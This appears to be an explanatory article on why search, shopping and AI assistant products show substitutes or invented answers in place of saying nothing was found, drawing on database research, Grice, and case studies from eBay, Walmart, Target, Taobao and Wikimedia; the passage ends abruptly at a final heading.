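# Why search, recommendation and AI assistant products avoid saying "nothing found" or "I don't know"

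## How a product can answer when it has nothing to give

Search engines, online shops, streaming services and AI assistants often receive requests they cannot meet, such as a search for a watch the shop does not carry or a question about an event that no reliable page describes. A search that matches nothing in the collection returns a null result, and engineers also call it a zero-result or zero-recall search. A product can report the failure with a statement of absence, a plain message that it did not find the thing, does not offer it or does not know. Many products show something else instead. Some of this is useful and some of it hides the failure, but the company may earn money in both cases, so its reasons are hard to judge from the screen alone.

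### Four replies to one request

A good example comes from database research of the mid-1980s. Motro, in *Query Generalization*, imagined a catalog of music recordings and a user who asks it for every recording of Chopin's Piano Concerto No. 3 by Rubinstein. Chopin did not write a third piano concerto. A product that receives this request can do one of four things:

- It can give a bare statement of absence, such as "No recordings found."
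- It can state that it has no recording of a third concerto and then list Rubinstein's recordings of the second. This is disclosed substitution. The recordings of the second concerto are near-miss substitutes, items or answers close to the request that appear in place of what the user asked for.
- It can list those same recordings under the words the user typed and leave out the statement of absence. This is undisclosed substitution.
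- It can invent an answer, for instance a record label and a year for a performance that nobody gave. When a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) produces a plausible but false statement of this sort, researchers call it a hallucination.

A conventional database returns only records it holds, so made-up results are mainly a problem with programs that compose text. Disclosed and undisclosed substitution are not as distinct as they appear in the list. For example, a gray sentence under the tenth result technically discloses the substitution, but many users will never see it.

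### Three kinds of absence

An empty list can mean that the item does not exist or that this shop does not sell it. It can also mean that the item is there but the search terms did not match it, for example because the user typed "trainers" where the seller wrote "sneakers," or misspelled a composer's name. Or it can mean that the system lacks the information, because its records are incomplete or its training never covered the subject.

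When a search fails because its words didn't match, showing a substitute usually fixes the problem. The user wanted the "sneakers", and few people would miss a message saying they had made a spelling mistake. Software can find substitutes through query relaxation, which drops or loosens parts of a search until something matches.

When an item does not exist or is not for sale, the usefulness of a substitute depends on how much broader the user's purpose is than the query. For example, a search for Rubinstein playing Chopin's third piano concerto, which does not exist, might return recordings of the second. Those results would suit a user who wants to hear Rubinstein play Chopin, but they wouldn't answer a user who is checking whether there was a third concerto, and they may lead that user to believe there was.

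Silent substitution is worst when the product does not know the answer. A shopper can see from a photograph that an item is the wrong brand, but someone who asks for a date or a drug dose usually does not know it and so cannot spot a wrong answer. The honest reply from an AI model is abstention, which means choosing to say that it does not know. Abstention is one form of non-response, which covers any reply that gives no answer, whether because of ignorance, company policy or a knowledge cutoff (the date after which the model's training material stops). Search engines have a related problem with data voids, which are topics with little reliable or relevant material. A search on such a topic may well return pages, so it does not count as a null result even though none of the pages are good.

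A system can partly tell which kind of absence it is facing. Motro proposed testing more general versions of the failed query, meaning queries whose answers contain the original query's answer. People who ask for female employees earning over $30,000 may be prepared to hear that there are none, but they are confident that some employees earn that much. So if every slightly more general query succeeds, the failure is genuine, and the system can offer those results as partial answers. If a more general query also fails, the user probably has a mistaken idea of what the database contains. In the Chopin case, dropping Rubinstein's name still yields nothing, while dropping the concerto's number yields plenty, so it is useful to tell the user that the catalog has no third concerto recorded by any artist.

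Motro notes in a footnote that the method can tell the user Chopin never wrote the piece only if the system assumes that its information on composers is complete. Without that assumption, it can report only what the catalog lacks. Search engines and language models can seldom assume their information is complete, so some of their reluctance to say "this does not exist" is justified.

### Why a list suggests a match

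A product that substitutes other results without saying so can mislead users even if every sentence on the page is true. Each recording in the list may have its correct title, but because the list appears under the user's search, the user can wrongly believe that the recordings match it. Philosophers of language have an account of how this happens.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people in conversation normally presume that the other party is cooperating. His cooperative principle covers more specific maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires, do not say what you believe is false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Listeners use the presumption to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and Grice called this unstated meaning a conversational implicature. In one of his examples, a motorist has run out of petrol and a passerby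 mentions a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant unless the passerby thought the garage was, or at least might be, open with petrol to sell, so the motorist is entitled to infer this. If the passerby knows that the garage closed last year, the remark about its location is still true, but it sends the motorist on a wasted walk.

Users read a results page much as they would a reply in conversation. They assume that the items listed are what they searched for, or something the system considers close enough. Grice observed that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead, and that a speaker can cancel an implicature (something implied but not stated) by adding a clause. "No exact match; here are similar items" is such a clause. It lets the product show the same substitutes without implying that they are what the user asked for.

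Two of Grice's other cases fit the replies of AI assistants. In one, a traveler asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The traveler needs a more specific answer, but can infer from the vague one that the speaker doesn't know the town. Naming a town at random would have looked more helpful. In the other, a speaker opts out by saying that their lips are sealed, which is close to a non-response that comes from company policy.

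Grice was writing about people with intentions, and a results page has none, although its designers do. What users have learned to expect matters more. Someone used to web search knows that lower results match the query less closely, and may infer very little from seeing a page there. Users infer more when the request is exact (a model number, a title, a named person) and when the page looks like an answer.

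### A bare "none" can mislead too

Reporting an empty result and stopping there is not enough, because it can leave the user with a false belief. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, a 1978 paper by S. Jerrold Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a user who asks a university database which students got an F in a course called CIS500 in the spring of 1977. The system returns an empty set. The user asks whether anyone failed and gets "No," then asks how many passed and gets "Zero." The user learns that the course wasn't taught that term only after asking a fourth question, whether anybody taught it. All four answers are correct, but the first three leave the user believing that the course was taught, a behavior Kaplan called "stonewalling."

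The explanation depends on what Kaplan called a presumption, a proposition that follows from every direct answer to a question except one. For example, a shopper might ask which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. Every answer except "None" entails that some department sells knives. A shopper who believed that no department sold knives would already know the answer and have no reason to ask, so by asking, the shopper reveals a belief that some department does. A respondent who knows this belief is false but says only "None" implicitly confirms it.

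Kaplan built a system called CO-OP to give better answers. It represented a question as a small network of sets and relations, such as students, grades of F, linguistics and courses. If the whole query found nothing, CO-OP ran each connected part as a separate query and reported the smallest part that also found nothing, for example "I don't know of any linguistics courses." The checks added no time to successful queries, and they needed no knowledge about universities beyond what the database and a dictionary already held. In a sample session on a live database of research projects, CO-OP found nothing in numerical methods sponsored by NASA Headquarters. It reported this and then offered a disclosed substitute, "But you might be interested in anything that Nasa Headquarters sponsors." Kaplan wrote more about the subject in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System*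 (1982).

The user in the sample session was hypothetical, and the 1978 paper did not measure how often real people misread a bare "None." It does show that computers of the time could report that nothing matched, correct the mistaken belief behind the question and suggest an alternative, all in one reply. Technical difficulty is therefore a weak excuse for not giving such replies when searching a well-structured catalog, though it is a better one for the open web.

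### What product teams count

In Kaplan's example, the stonewalled user typed four questions when one good reply would have been enough. A team that judged its product by the number of questions users asked would have counted this as a success.

Engagement metrics are measures of use, such as searches, clicks, time spent and daily users, by which a company judges a product team. Shops and search teams often also track the zero-result rate, the share of searches that return nothing, and try to lower it. The rate falls whether a team improves its matching or fills the page with irrelevant results.

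Microsoft came across an extreme case by accident. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, reported that a bug in an experiment on the company's search engine, Bing, had given some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People searched again because the first attempt had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements now looked relatively good. To explain how a worse product could score better, the paper split the monthly count of queries into three factors:

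distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. More sessions per user is a good sign because satisfied people come back. More queries per session can mean that people are struggling, though a fall can also mean that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues recommended raising sessions per user and advised against judging an experiment by query counts or revenue alone. A later handbook chapter by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, *Introduction and Motivation*, describes Bing as weighing revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. The episode is therefore not evidence that Microsoft degraded its results on purpose, but it does show that doing so would have improved the usual metrics for a while.

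How a company makes money from a user who stays depends on the product. A shop earns a margin or a commission if the visitor buys a substitute, and nothing if the visitor reads "not sold here" and leaves. Advertisers pay a search engine or a feed for clicks and views. A subscription service gains little from one more search, but it needs the customer to renew.

### When concealment pays

Suppose a shop has no match and will show a near-miss substitute in any case. It still has to decide whether to say so. Leaving out the statement of absence pays when

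(extra chance of a sale or continued use) × (its value) > (chance the user notices) × (value of the trust lost)

The inequality is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers here are invented. In this example, 4 in 100 users buy the substitute when the shop discloses the mismatch, and 7 in 100 buy it when the shop does not. If each sale brings $10 of profit, hiding the mismatch earns the shop an extra 3% of $10, or 30 cents per search.

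| Situation | Chance the user notices | Value of trust lost | Expected loss | Concealment pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert user, good rival shops | 40% | $2.00 | 80 cents | No |
| User cannot easily see the mismatch | 10% | $2.00 | 20 cents | Yes |
| Alert user, nowhere else to go | 40% | $0.50 | 20 cents | Yes |

With $2 of trust at stake, hiding the mismatch is profitable when fewer than 15% of users notice. The left side includes only the extra gain from hiding it. Most of the sales in this example (4 of the 7) would have happened with an honest label, so we can infer little about motive from the presence of substitutes alone.

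Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, modeled a closely related trade-off. A platform can send visitors past something they do not want, such as an advertisement, before they reach what they came for. This diversion raises revenue per visit but reduces the number of visits. Platforms that charge users for access have less reason to divert them, because the fee depends on how much users value the visit. If the platform can change its level of diversion after users have arrived, the model has only one equilibrium, in which the platform diverts everyone, which is a stricter form of the second row of the table.

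The third row needs a qualification. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, competing platforms divert users at least as much as a monopoly does, because a monopolist earns more from each visitor and so loses more when one stays away. The comparison reverses if the monopolist already serves the whole market and nobody leaves. Diversion also falls or stays the same as users see competing platforms as more alike. Users are therefore protected by a real readiness to go elsewhere or do without, and the number of rival firms is a poor guide to that readiness.

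Timing also favors hiding a null result. The sale shows up in this week's experiment, but the lost trust appears months later, spread over many visits, and only if someone looks for it. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) presents a method for measuring how Google search users learn from experience, and reports that poor advertisements taught people to ignore later ones. The evidence concerns advertisements, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiding a null result, but it was strong enough for Google to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

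## eBay: rewriting searches that match no listing

On eBay, a listing usually disappears once someone buys the item, so a search that worked last month may match nothing today. In *Rewriting Null E-Commerce Queries to Recommend Products*, Singh, Parikh and Sundaresan (2012), who all worked at eBay, described a system that replaces a failed search with a looser one and shows the shopper the results. They acknowledged that some shops already dropped words from failed searches, but they documented a method and published numbers, and later researchers at eBay and Home Depot cite their paper.

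Query relaxation is now so common that companies test new rewriting software against older versions, and the gains over those versions are small. *Relevance Matters* (2026) reports that in a seven-day live test, a new rewriter raised the share of visitors who bought something by 0.18% over the previous one.

### The case for filling the page

eBay handled more than 100 million searches a day in 2012. The ones that found nothing averaged 3.83 words, against 2.37 for the rest, and every extra word is another chance to fail. A shopper who asks for a particular kitchen faucet with a sprayer and chrome handles gets an empty page if eBay has the faucet but not the chrome. Mismatched wording caused other failures: a buyer who typed "size 5 clock key" would never see one seller's "universal clock key".

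Null searches were also rarely repeated. Each distinct one appeared 1.45 times on average, compared with about 20 times for searches that found something, and any two days had only 7% of their null searches in common. eBay therefore couldn't prepare answers in advance or learn from what earlier shoppers had clicked after the same search, so it needed a method that worked on queries nobody had typed before.

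The commercial argument was that shoppers who hit a search with no results bought at 0.63 times the rate of shoppers who did not. The ratio was 0.68 for power users (people who had spent more than a certain amount on the site) and 0.61 for novices.

The comparison can't show whether the empty page caused the missing 37% of sales. One shopper in the paper wanted cheap spare parts for a toy helicopter, tried three wordings, found nothing each time and left. If eBay had no such parts, a better page might not have saved the sale. People who type long, specific searches may also be harder to please wherever they shop. On the other hand, people who search a lot are more likely to hit an empty page and may be keener than average to buy, which would hide some of the page's effect. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the ratio suggests.

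IIT Kharagpur's *Query Augmentation in an Ecommerce Search System*, lecture slides on this research, adds that novices are twice as likely to give up after an empty page, while power users usually reword the search and carry on. This fits the idea that the page itself does harm, mostly to people who don't know how to recover. But eBay identified power users by how much they spent, so we would expect them to keep buying anyway. To separate the explanations, eBay would have to randomly show some shoppers the empty page and others substitutes. The 2012 paper reports no such experiment.

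### Using sold items to work out what the shopper meant

Dropping words from a search can change its subject entirely. On eBay, the search "hk 450gt pro", for a model helicopter kit, matched no listings, while the shortened "hk pro" matched many across car parts, electronics, collectibles, computers and sporting goods.

Singh and colleagues noticed that a search with no live matches had often matched something in the past, and that the old listings showed which part of the shop it belonged to. Their method has five steps:

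1. Run the failed search, unchanged, on every listing from the past six or twelve months, including items that have since sold.
2. Work out how the matching old listings divide among eBay's categories. The estimated probability that the shopper wants a category is the number of matches in that category divided by all the matches.
3. Keep the few categories that score well above the average.
4. Shorten the search, first by one word, then by two, and so on.
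5. Run the shortened searches on live listings, but only inside the categories from step 3, and show the results.

The old listings are only a guide to the category, and the shopper never sees them.

The paper's main example is "state fair schnibbles pattern", a search for a quilt pattern. It matched no live listing but 14 old ones. Eight of those were in Quilt Patterns, four in quilting books and one each in kits and tools, so Quilt Patterns got a probability of 8/14, or 57%. Removing one word still found nothing, whichever word it was. Removing two gave these results:

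| Shortened search | Live listings in all of eBay | Live listings in Quilt Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| state fair | 3,110 | 0 |
| fair pattern | 468 | 7 |
| state pattern | 328 | 8 |
| schnibbles pattern | 79 | 68 |
| state schnibbles | 0 | 0 |
| fair schnibbles | 0 | 0 |

Without the category, there would have been 3,985 results, 78% of them from "state fair", which is also the title of a film. Adding the category reduces the total to 83, of which 68 come from "schnibbles pattern".

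These are still near-miss substitutes, because none of them matches all four words, but they may be good ones. The paper mentions a power user who typed a misspelled version of the same search, found nothing, and later bought a pattern called "schnibbles george". That purchase would have been less useful to a quilter who needed the State Fair pattern to finish a project.

The system was fast enough, running an average of 2.8 extra searches per failed query and taking 63 milliseconds. But it had to keep an index of more than a billion past listings in memory, and that expense mattered later.

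### How many empty searches it rescued

The researchers replayed 120,000 searches from eBay's logs that had returned no results, and found at least one live item for 39% of them. Seven people then judged the results for 200 queries, with at least two judges per query, and found at least one good item for 77.2% of those queries.

The paper doesn't combine the two figures, but we can:

- 39% × 77.2% ≈ 30% of null searches end with at least one good item on the page.
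- 39% × 22.8% ≈ 9% end with only poor items.
- The remaining 61% stay empty.

This assumes that the 200 judged queries were typical of the searches for which the system found something. They can't have been typical of all null searches, because then at most about 39% of them could have had a good item. With only 200 queries, sampling error alone puts the first figure between roughly 28% and 32%, consistent with the paper's summary of "more than 25%".

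This standard was lenient, since a page with one suitable listing and forty unsuitable ones would pass. The judges were also guessing what someone else had wanted. Another test used 100,000 sessions in which a power user got no results from a search and later bought something. The method picked the exact category of the purchase 55% of the time and the right broader category 74% of the time. These were probably the easier cases, since all of these shoppers found something to buy. None of the tests measured whether the substitutes led to more sales.

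The paper also gives two conflicting figures for a number that matters to the method, the share of null searches that match something in a year of old listings. One is 22%, from a sample of 500,000 searches. The other is 63%, given with a figure of 28% for six months. A year of listings includes the latest six months, so the yearly figure should not be 22% if the six-month figure is 28%, unless the samples differ in a way the paper doesn't explain. The 63% fits better with the replay, in which the system also found a category for 63% of searches.

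### Choosing which words to drop or replace

Five years later, eBay was not using the 2012 method. In *Query Rewrite for Null and Low Search Results in eCommerce*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2017), also at eBay, wrote that the company's current system dropped words at random and relied on the ranking software to move better matches up. For "led brake light nano made in taiwan", this could mean keeping "made in taiwan" and dropping "brake light". They considered the 2012 method too resource-intensive to reproduce because it used a huge database of old items.

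The alternative method labels each word in the search and sorts the words into tiers, with brands, product names and the first noun phrase at the top, then attributes such as color and size, then filler. The software drops words from the lowest tier first. To interpret an ambiguous word, it first predicts the shopping category. "Watt" is usually a unit of power, but in a search for a spaghetti platter it is a pottery brand, so the software keeps it.

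A second program replaces words instead of dropping them. It learned from 380 million pairs of searches in which a user had changed one search into another. Given a failed query q₀, it looks for the replacement q₁ that maximizes

P(q₀ | q₁)^γ × P(q₁)

The first factor is how likely someone who means q₁ is to type q₀, the second is how common q₁ is as a search, and γ sets the balance between them. The program replaces the old query only if the new one is more probable, as when it changes "iphone watch" to "apple watch".

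Tan and colleagues tested both programs on 3,000 searches that had found few or no items, and compared the suggestions with what the users themselves typed next. The user's exact rewording was among the top five suggestions 54.6% of the time for dropping and 66.4% for replacement. That is a decent result, since the users presumably knew what they wanted. But dropping even one word from a short query can go wrong. Without the size, a search for "boden shoes 30" returns women's shoes instead of children's. The paper reports an overall category accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 74% for the 2012 method, but the two studies used different queries and definitions, so these figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

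Sometimes dropping words from a search won't help, whichever words are chosen. *Query Rewrite for Low Performing Queries in E-commerce Based On Customer Behavior*, by Zhao, White and Javed at the home improvement chain Home Depot, gives the example of "Tide pen", which customers use to mean a stain remover called Tide To Go. Searching for "Tide" alone finds laundry detergent, and searching for "pen" alone finds ballpoint pens. Their system instead learned from searches that customers made in the same visit, and it found rewrites such as "coffee makers" for "coffee pots".

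A rewrite counted as a success if its meaning was similar to that of the original search and it drew at least 40% more clicks. The similarity requirement matters because a click can come from a shopper who has found the right thing or from one who is checking whether a substitute will do.

### When something always matches

Every method so far begins with a search that matches nothing. Large shops have since adopted embedding-based retrieval, which doesn't fail in this way. A neural network turns the query and each product into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings. It learns from past shopping to give similar numbers to queries and products that belong together. The shop then shows the products whose numbers are closest to the query's, usually measured by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

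Embedding search solves much of the vocabulary problem because it places "trainers" and "sneakers" close together. But some product is always the closest, even if the shop has never sold what the query describes. Unlike a keyword search, which automatically returns nothing when no listing contains the words, an embedding search returns nothing only if someone has set a cutoff for how close a match must be.

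Choosing that cutoff is harder than it sounds. As Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval*, explained from their work at Walmart, the usual training only teaches the network to score good products above bad ones for the same query. A similarity of, say, 0.7 might mean an excellent match for one search and a poor match for another. So they added a small network that reads the query and adjusts the scale. In its simplest form the rule is to keep a product if

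a × (cosine similarity) + b ≥ t

where a and b depend on the query and the threshold t is the same for all queries. For "starbucks pineapple passion fruit juice", a version of the filter removed four of the five irrelevant products in the top ten, among them Goya and Dole pineapple juice.

Walmart then tested the filter on live shoppers, with the threshold set to keep 99% of relevant products. On the searches it affected, human reviewers found that precision, the share of exact matches, rose by 5% in the top five results and 4% in the top ten. Orders changed by +0.03% and the value of sales by −0.11%, neither distinguishable from zero, so Walmart removed some of its worst substitutes without measurably reducing orders or sales. The test is weaker evidence about empty pages, because Walmart kept its keyword search running alongside and most shoppers would still have seen a full page.

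A stricter cutoff risks telling shoppers that nothing was found when the shop has what they want. When Rossi and colleagues looked at the searches where their filter wrongly removed good products, they found rare brand names, numbers and misspellings. Keyword search struggles with many of the same queries. But an empty result is sometimes correct. Using a public collection of Bing questions, with ten candidate passages per query, the researchers looked at queries where their filter removed every passage and a plain similarity cutoff did not. About 70% of these queries had no relevant passage among the candidates.

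Papers from the past two years differ in whether they describe a cutoff for weak matches. *Embedding based retrieval for long tail search queries in ecommerce* (Kekuda, Zhang and Udayashankar, 2025) describes adding embedding search at Best Buy to help with rare queries, and reports a 3% rise in conversion. It describes no cutoff, and it counts viewing a product's page as a conversion, so the 3% may not all be sales. *Taxonomy-based Negative Sampling In Personalized Semantic Search for E-commerce* (2025) describes a system that removes items with low similarity scores before the shopper sees them.

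*Retail Product Search* (Sonagara, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Target, the American retailer, that reads the brand, gender and size from a query, predicts the item type and category, and removes embedding matches that conflict with any of these. In a four-week live test, adding this kind of search to Target's keyword search cut null searches by about half. The share of search sessions ending in a purchase rose by 0.98%, and order value per visitor rose by 1.10%. Some pages stayed empty because the filters had removed every candidate, which Target accepted in exchange for fewer bad matches.

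The 0.98% covers all searches, including the great majority that would have found something anyway, so we can't tell how much of it came from filling empty pages. In the same series of tests, Target tried an off-the-shelf embedding model that it had not trained on its own shoppers' behavior, and order conversion fell by 6.57%. Showing loosely related products on every search lost sales, so Target, at least, had a commercial incentive to show good substitutes rather than fill the page with anything at all.

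### Broadening the search, then checking the results

Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, loosens searches and then filters the results. Its customers increasingly type whole sentences, such as a request for a men's linen blazer at 500 to 800 yuan for a beach wedding, not solid black and with no large patterns. Few listings match all of that word for word. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes several looser versions of the request, and a second model that checks every item found against the original wording and removes those that don't fit. The second model reads customer reviews and text in the product photographs as well as the listing's title.

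Neither loosening nor checking works well alone. On 10,000 Taobao searches, loosening without checking found 85% of the relevant items, but only 48% of the items it showed were relevant. When checking was used without loosening, 84% of the items shown were relevant, but it found only 42% of the relevant items. Using both brought the two figures to 82% and 79%.

In a month-long live test, the share of searches with at least ten relevant results rose from 77.0% to 91.4%, and clicks per session rose from 0.82 to 1.18. In an audit of 200 requests with several conditions, the first page met every condition 84% of the time, compared with 41% for the old system. None of the live measures counted purchases. If the checker removes much of the first page, the software still fetches more items to fill it, but those items must pass the check too, so trying to show a full page does less harm.

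How successful a search appears depends on what the company counts as relevant. Rossi and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct when they measured Walmart's results. Wang and colleagues, in a separate test on a public set of Amazon searches, also counted substitutes, which they describe as common practice. The grading instructions printed in *PRECISE* (2026), a paper on using language models to grade Amazon's search results, count a product as "Relevant" if it meets some but not all of the shopper's criteria. This is reasonable if the goal is to catch absurd results. But a shop that grades near-miss substitutes as successes may have no figure in its reports that falls when it fails to find what people asked for.

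### What "Never Null" sells

Shops that don't build their own search can buy it from companies such as Lucidworks, which offers an embedding system called Never Null, a name that refers to the absence of empty results pages. Lucidworks' *Why It's Time to Say Goodbye to Your Zero Results* argues that shops should no longer show zero results at all. In its example, a search for "pumpernickel crackers", a product that doesn't exist, brings up similar products that sell well.

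The company's main evidence is a Lucidworks case study, *Using AI to eliminate search dead ends*, about an unnamed retailer that Lucidworks places among the world's five largest. Over the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, searches with no results fell by 91% compared with the previous year, orders influenced by search rose by 30%, and their value rose by 28%. The case study's list of failing searches starts with those for brands and products the retailer doesn't carry. Better matching can't find these items, so anything the page shows is a substitute.

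The 91% is believable but not very informative, because an embedding search without a strict cutoff will nearly always return something. The 30% is weak evidence because a year-on-year comparison has no control group, so the figure includes the effects of everything else that changed, including prices, advertising, stock and the number of people shopping online. An earlier Lucidworks page about the same case has a 2021 copyright notice, so the sale may have been the one in 2020. If it was, the comparison year was 2019, before the pandemic sent many shoppers online. The number of orders counted as "influenced by search" may also grow simply because more searches now lead to a page with products.

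Target's test had a control group and showed a gain of only about 1% in order conversion. There is good reason to doubt a figure thirty times as large from a seller's own before-and-after comparison, even though the two retailers differ and a shop with worse search has more to gain.

### Telling shoppers which words were dropped

A shop can do all this without hiding the failed search. eBay was disclosing failed searches years before the 2012 paper. In a short design blog post, *eBay's "fewer words" search*, Jason (2005) praised how the site handled a search for "Ludwig Fab 4 Classic". The page reported zero results, then offered searches with fewer words and showed how many items each would find. The shopper could see that the exact item wasn't there and choose which word to drop.

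A label of this kind takes almost no extra work to produce when the software drops words, because it already has both versions of the search. For the quilter, it could read "No listings for 'state fair schnibbles pattern'. Showing 68 for 'schnibbles pattern'." The label is most useful when the shopper is mistaken about what exists. The slides from IIT Kharagpur give the example of a search for a 32 GB iPod nano, which the shop has to correct to 16 GB. If the shop does this silently, some people will buy the smaller player without noticing, and others will keep looking elsewhere for the larger one.

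Embedding search makes labels harder to write because the software hasn't dropped a particular word that the label could name. The label may have to be a vague "similar items". The filters described above could help produce a more specific message, such as "We don't carry this brand". Target's software already identifies the brand and size a shopper asked for, so it could check whether any result has them, and Taobao's checker writes a short reason for each decision. Neither company's paper describes using its filter for this purpose.

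The label on rewritten search results also has to be true. In *eBay Search*, Liz Morton, who writes a trade blog for online sellers, described a page with a message saying that there were no results for "plink variety pack" and that the items shown were for "pink variety pack" instead. But the first seven items were what the shopper had wanted, and five had the exact search phrase in their titles. Morton repeated the search and got the same page. The cause isn't known, but an error like this could occur if one part of the system writes the message and another finds the items.

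More recently, eBay has experimented with a gentler form of labeling. *AI Guided Accelerator For Search Experience* (Yetukuri, Elyasi and colleagues, 2025) describes results pages with several rows of products, each headed by the search that produced it. Someone who types "27 inch monitor" might see one row for "27 inch IPS monitor" and another for "27 inch 4k monitor". The headings show that the items come from a different search, but not whether the original one failed. Suggestions written by a language model drew 32% more clicks and 38% more conversions than eBay's existing related searches, while an earlier version that relied only on past users' searches did far worse than the existing ones. Both comparisons measure the quality of the suggestions, so they don't show the effect of the headings themselves.

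No published test appears to compare how shoppers respond to the same substitutes with and without a label. Walmart's trial comes closest, but it removed poor matches instead of labeling them. Any large shop could easily run the experiment by showing everyone the same relaxed results for searches that match nothing, with a plain notice above them for half the shoppers. Because lost trust is slow to show, the shop would need to count returned goods and visits over the following months as well as same-day sales.

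## Wikipedia and PubMed: empty searches without a sales motive

eBay can lose a sale when a search returns nothing. Wikipedia and PubMed have nothing to sell but also try to avoid empty results, so the hope of a sale can't be the only reason services do this. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that owns Wikipedia and lives mainly on donations, spent part of 2015 trying to halve its zero-result rate. PubMed, a free index of medical research run by the US government's National Library of Medicine, loosens many searches that would otherwise fail.

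### Wikimedia's plan to halve the rate

Wikimedia formed its Discovery department in April 2015 to work on search and related tools. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Engineering/2015-16 Q1 Goals* (2015) gave the department a target for July to September of cutting the share of searches with no results from about 25% to about 12.5%, without lowering the share of users who clicked on a result. The condition about clicks guarded against filling the page with irrelevant articles.

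The engineers organized their work around this number. *Ensure that zero-results rate progresses according to plan*, an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, proposes an automated test that would rerun a sample of past searches and compare the rate with the schedule. Another entry (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2015) describes a two-week trial of new software for English Wikipedia's search box, judged only by the zero-result rate.

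The team missed the target. The closing note in *EPIC*, the Wikimedia Phabricator entry for the goal, says that the team's changes had helped, but that trying to halve the rate "would probably ultimately be more harmful than helpful." The note doesn't explain why, but the team's research into failed searches suggests some reasons.

### Many of the failed searches came from software

Trey Jones, an engineer on the team, examined 500,000 searches that had found nothing on the larger Wikipedias, all from little more than an hour on July 23, 2015. Several patterns, which partly overlap, looked like the work of programs:

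| What the search contained | Share of the empty searches |
|---|---|
| A DOI, the identification code of a scholarly paper | 10.0% |
| A title with a long number, apparently a timestamp, in front of it | 5.6% |
| Terms joined by AND, mostly an article's title and the title of something it links to | 3.5% |
| The stray word "quot," probably a leftover from web page code | 1.2% |
| A film or TV title in a fixed format | 1.1% |

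The DOI searches seemed to come from Lagotto, software that counts online mentions of research papers. It had sent about 1,900 of them to nearly every one of 25 language editions. If Lagotto was checking whether any article cited a paper, an empty result was the correct answer when none did. Another 1,998 searches contained the literal text "{searchTerms}", evidently a placeholder that some program had failed to fill in.

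The first two rows of the table make up almost 16% of the sample. If the 25% rate covered similar traffic, leaving out those two groups would have lowered it by about three percentage points without improving the results for readers. In samples from the two previous weeks, DOI searches ranged from about 15,000 to 100,000, so the rate could rise or fall with the workload of one outside program.

Other failures affected real readers, and the team could fix them. Wikipedia's search box used to look only for titles that began with the typed letters. *Discovery*, a Wikimedia Foundation blog post about the team's work, gives the example of "How do I deploy a parachute", which found nothing, although "parachute" led straight to the article. The team replaced this system with a "completion suggester" that offers likely titles as people type, and expected it to lower the zero-result rate by around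 10%.

Question marks also caused trouble because the software treated them as wildcards, symbols that stand for an unknown letter. Jones recommended ending this, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *From Zero To Hero 2* records that the engineers began removing question marks from searches. Jones also suggested rerunning poorly performing quoted searches without the quotation marks, calling this "an easy win". That is riskier because people usually type quotation marks when they want the exact phrase.

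A later analysis by the Wikimedia Foundation found that paired quotation marks were among the best predictors of a search returning no results. But the form of a search barely predicted whether users would click on a result. So the team could lower the zero-result rate by fixing punctuation and still not know whether readers were finding what they wanted.

### Measuring satisfaction as well

Clicks were also a poor measure of whether a search had succeeded. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Research:Measuring User Search Satisfaction* explains that the old method counted a success when someone opened an article, found it useless and went back, and a failure when someone noticed a typo, corrected it and went directly to the right page. The researchers therefore began recording how long people kept a page open after a search. In their test data, users had closed half the pages within a minute.

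By April 2016 the team was reporting a satisfaction score based on this reading time alongside the zero-result rate. According to the minutes in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia monthly activities meetings/Quarterly reviews/Discovery, April 2016* (2016), satisfaction had risen from 28% to 35%. The zero-result rate had fallen 26% since the last quarter of 2015, to 22%, and the team credited the completion suggester for the drop. These figures imply an earlier rate of about 30%, above the 25% the team had started from. The rate had risen before the suggester was introduced, but the team may also have changed which searches it counted.

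Dan Garry, who was responsible for the original goal, told the meeting that the rate should never reach zero, because some searches ought to return nothing. Reading time is also a flawed measure, because someone who finds a date in five seconds and leaves will look dissatisfied. The team had planned to survey users about their satisfaction but dropped the survey to work on other things.

Wikimedia has since studied searches that end without a click, which made up about 48% of full-text desktop searches in 2024. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Classify fulltext search abandonment* reports no single cause. Most of these searches were well formed and looked like article titles, but sometimes Wikipedia had no article on the subject. Abandoned searches also seemed a better source of ideas for new articles than empty searches. This is plausible because a search for a person who has no article will often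 find other articles that mention the name, so it won't count as empty.

### What the target says about motive

eBay could point to the purchases it was losing when searches failed. Wikimedia had no purchases to lose, and it chased the same number anyway. A company's effort to eliminate empty pages is therefore weak evidence of a profit motive, because people who simply want a search engine to work better will do the same.

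Wikimedia isn't a perfectly disinterested comparison, because people who use Wikipedia more may also donate more. The same 2015 goals included a 10% increase in engagement with Wikipedia's Android app and preparations for a large fundraising campaign. But the stated purpose of the search target was to improve people's experience of searching, and nothing in the team's records connects it with donations.

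Asking whether a service tells people that it didn't find what they asked for is more useful than asking about its motive, because anyone can check the page. Disclosure doesn't reveal the motive either. In 2005, eBay, a commercial site, was reporting zero results and offering shorter searches. But users who are told that a result doesn't match their search can judge the substitute, whatever the reason for showing it.

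### When Wikipedia has no article

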